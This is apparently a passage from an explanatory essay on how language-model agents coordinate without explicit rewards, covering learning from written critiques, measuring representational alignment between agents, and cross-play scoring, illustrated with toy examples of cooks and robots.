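These results come from 2025 models on a simple task, but language models also struggle with harder ones. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of language models earned about 6% of the available reward at every difficulty level. Some tasks required agents to agree on a target, move into position and act at the same moment.

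### Where the number remains

Most of these experiments still give the agents numbers. Sinishaw and colleagues show them a table of payoffs, Hayler and colleagues put the payoffs in the game's description, and Yadav and colleagues ask them to maximize revenue. The models receive these numbers as text, and no learning algorithm uses them to adjust the models.

Training the models also involved numbers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers usually train a second model to turn these preferences into scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also uses numerical scores, and DeepSeek-R1, one of the models that Yadav and colleagues tested, was trained this way.

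"Without a reward" therefore means that nobody wrote a reward for the new task or trained the agents on it. This can still save a lot of work, but the earlier rewards may have taught a model to answer questions well without teaching it to work in a team. Across the eight models in Yadav and colleagues' study, general ability barely correlated with team performance (r = 0.16).

### Learning from written feedback

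Language-model agents can also improve between attempts without a numerical reward. In *LangMARL*, for example, they learn from a critic's written comments.

Such comments can identify the cause of a failure. When one cook holds on to an onion, the task reward is zero, but a comment could name the cook and suggest passing the onion on.

But agents can learn the wrong lessons from language too. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* also tested a curriculum in which agents carried lessons from earlier games into later ones. The early games favoured defection, and performance fell by 27.4% because the agents applied pessimistic lessons from short games too widely.

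Hayler and colleagues found that software can discover coordination principles that work better than those written by people. The agents receive only words, but the researchers still need the game's score to compare the principles.

### Aligned internal representations

Su and colleagues say that to coordinate without messages, agents would need world models trained on similar data and a way to detect when their internal representations of "cooperation" diverge. A representation is the pattern of numbers inside a network that stands for a situation or concept. Two agents would be aligned if they grouped situations the same way and connected them to compatible actions.

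Aligned representations are not enough for coordination. Copies of one model represent the same input in the same way, but copies of o3 shared too little information, and copies of several smaller models failed when they had to choose different actions. Two identical robots at an aisle may both wait or both advance unless something distinguishes them, such as a rule that the robot with the lower serial number goes first.

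Measuring alignment between different models is also difficult. Suppose one agent represents "light on" as (1, 0) and "light off" as (0, 1), while another does the opposite. The cosine between their vectors for "light on" is 0, but this may only be because the two networks order their dimensions differently. Researchers can instead compare the distances between vectors within each agent. The vectors for "light on" and "light off" are √2 apart in both agents, which suggests perfect alignment.

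However, one agent may associate "light on" with a cat and the other with a dog. Measuring the distance between the two signals would not reveal this mismatch. Researchers would also have to measure the distance from each signal to each animal, so they need to know in advance which concepts matter.

LangGround avoids part of this problem by training all messages to match the same set of language vectors. But when only a quarter of the situations on a larger map had example messages, the average cosine similarity in the remaining situations was 0.19. Even if the messages matched perfectly, agents could describe a situation the same way and still respond to it differently.

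A more direct test compares how agents perform with copies of themselves and with each other. For agents i and j in a game with two roles, Hayler and colleagues define the cross-play score as

J(i, j) = ½ [score with i in role 1 and j in role 2 + score with j in role 1 and i in role 2]

Two agents with opposite codes for the cat and the dog could each score 10 when paired with a copy of themselves but −10 when paired with each other. Pairing the two agents reveals this conflict even if their descriptions are identical, but the test requires a score for the task.

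Without a score, people can compare what agents do in the same situations. Suppose two furniture robots both announce "I will cooperate", but one then stays out of its partner's half of the workbench while the other holds out a table leg for its partner to take. The leg is never collected. If the robots choose the same action in 95 of 100 test situations, they may seem well aligned, but the other five could be all the handovers in the test.
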